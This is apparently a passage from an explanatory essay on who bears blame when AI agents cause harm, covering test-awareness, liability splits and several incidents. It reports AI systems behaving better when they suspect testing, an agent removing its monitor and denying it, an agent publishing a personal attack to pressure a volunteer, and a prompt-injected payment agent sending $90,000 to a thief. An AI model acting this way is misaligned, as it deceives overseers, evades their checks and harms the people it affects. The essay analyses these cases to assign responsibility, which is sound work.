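If the model suspects it is being tested in 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.9%. If it suspects this in only 10% of its real tasks, it misbehaves in 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.1% of them, almost five times the measured rate.

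All these numbers are invented, and a model could suspect a test without behaving any differently. Researchers can partly check whether suspicion changes behavior by suppressing the internal signals that accompany it. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so some of its good behavior in tests may have depended on suspecting them.

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust as the cars were driven. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed the cars to cheat, but an AI model can, without anyone intending it, learn during training to behave differently when tested.

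Tests can also miss a failure because nobody thought to look for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. When staff began using it, it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited use.

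Monitoring agents while they work is the equivalent of measuring exhaust on the road. OpenAI's agents weakened that safeguard in October, so developers need to put the monitors where an agent can't change them.

### Who else can be at fault?

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent had caused an outage at its cloud business. Amazon called it user error because an employee had broader access than the company intended. That may be accurate, and someone who lets an agent change a live system without approval deserves some blame. But Amazon says it has since required a second person to review such access, which is a change to the system around the agent.

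People who run agents unsupervised take a similar risk. In a case described by Anthropic (2026), a volunteer for matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Whoever ran the agent may not have wanted this, but had apparently let it publish without review.

Outsiders can also use a technique called prompt injection, hiding hostile instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email. The agent reads both the email and its user's request as text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. This is criminal misuse, but developers can foresee it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that they may never be able to prevent it completely.

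Businesses can share the blame because they often decide which accounts an agent can reach and when it has to ask a person for approval. Killoran and Park (2026) point out in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that under existing law, developers can face product liability, organizations that deploy a system can be negligent, and careless users can share the fault.

### Dividing responsibility for one loss

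Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to pay its bills. An employee asks it to pay the month's repair invoices. One invoice comes from a thief posing as a plumber, who hid instructions in it for the agent to send him the tenants' deposits. The agent transfers $90,000, and the police never find the thief.

The thief deserves the most blame, and would owe the whole sum if anyone could catch him. The employee gave an ordinary instruction and had no reason to expect a theft. How the remaining blame divides between the developer and the agency depends on the facts. In version A, the developer sold the agent with a rule that a person must approve large payments, and the agency turned the rule off to save time. In version B, the developer never included such a rule and kept quiet about tests in which the agent had obeyed hidden text. In both versions, the agency carelessly gave the agent access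 to the deposits when it needed only the repair account. A jury might divide the loss like this:

| Party | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30%, or $27,000 | 75%, or $67,500 |
| Letting agency | 70%, or $63,000 | 25%, or $22,500 |
| Employee | Nothing | Nothing |

These percentages are a judgment about fault, and another jury could choose different ones. They have to add up to 100%, even though an approval rule, narrower access or an agent that ignored the hidden text could each have prevented the entire $90,000 loss.

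If the approval rule had been on and the employee had clicked "approve", she would look much more guilty, but whether she was would depend on how the screen worked. If it showed her one unusual transfer in red, she should have stopped it. But if she had to review 200 routine requests a day, she was a moral crumple zone, meaning a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

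In some states, a jury may also assign the absent thief a share of the fault, which could reduce what the tenants recover because each defendant pays only its own share. If the jury assigned the thief 60%, the tenants might recover $36,000 from the other two. Under Europe's new directive, the maker of a defective product remains liable for the full loss even when a third party exploits a vulnerability in it.

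American tenants would probably have to prove that the developer was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Carelessness is harder to prove while norms for reasonable precautions are still emerging. Anat Lior, who criticized SB 3444's protection for developers, says courts don't always need to understand how a model works. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

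Blame for the Medicare breach is easier to divide, because OpenAI was the developer, the deploying organization and the user. Services Australia left a weakness in its website and owes Australians better security, but that is a poor reason to reduce OpenAI's share.

### Blaming a "rogue" AI

Companies can also avoid responsibility by blaming the machine instead of the people who built or deployed it. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about refunds, and the airline refused to honor it. Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

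Killoran and Park argue that an AI system can't be responsible, because it can't understand a moral wrong or make amends for one. Treating it as responsible absolves its designers and the institutions that use it. They still think officials should listen when the public blames an AI, because the complaint often indicates what went wrong. For example, patients who say nobody could overrule the algorithm may be describing an organization that relies on it too much.

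An organization can also shift responsibility from its software to its staff. Families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. The lawsuit's error rate comes from denials that patients appealed, and fewer than 1% appealed, so the rate for all denials could be much lower. Besides who signed the decisions, a court would need to know whether the reviewers had the time and authority to disagree with the algorithm.

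Researchers in systems safety, who study how accidents arise in complex organizations, reject the search for a single culprit. Kroll and colleagues write that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, because of how the parts interact. They also warn that common approaches to AI safety push responsibility down to front-line developers and consumers. They prefer to redesign the system so that the dangerous situation can't arise.

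On this view, "the agent went rogue" is a poor explanation of the Medicare breach. A persistent agent had internet access without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI did not discover what it had done until weeks later. People at OpenAI could have changed any of these conditions.

If every part of an organization contributed to an accident, this approach can let managers say that nobody in particular was at fault. Investigators can guard against this by recording who had the power to change each condition and what that person knew at the time. They also need to examine the model itself. Better supervision might have revealed sooner that the agent had removed its monitor, but OpenAI would still have to find out why the agent denied doing so.
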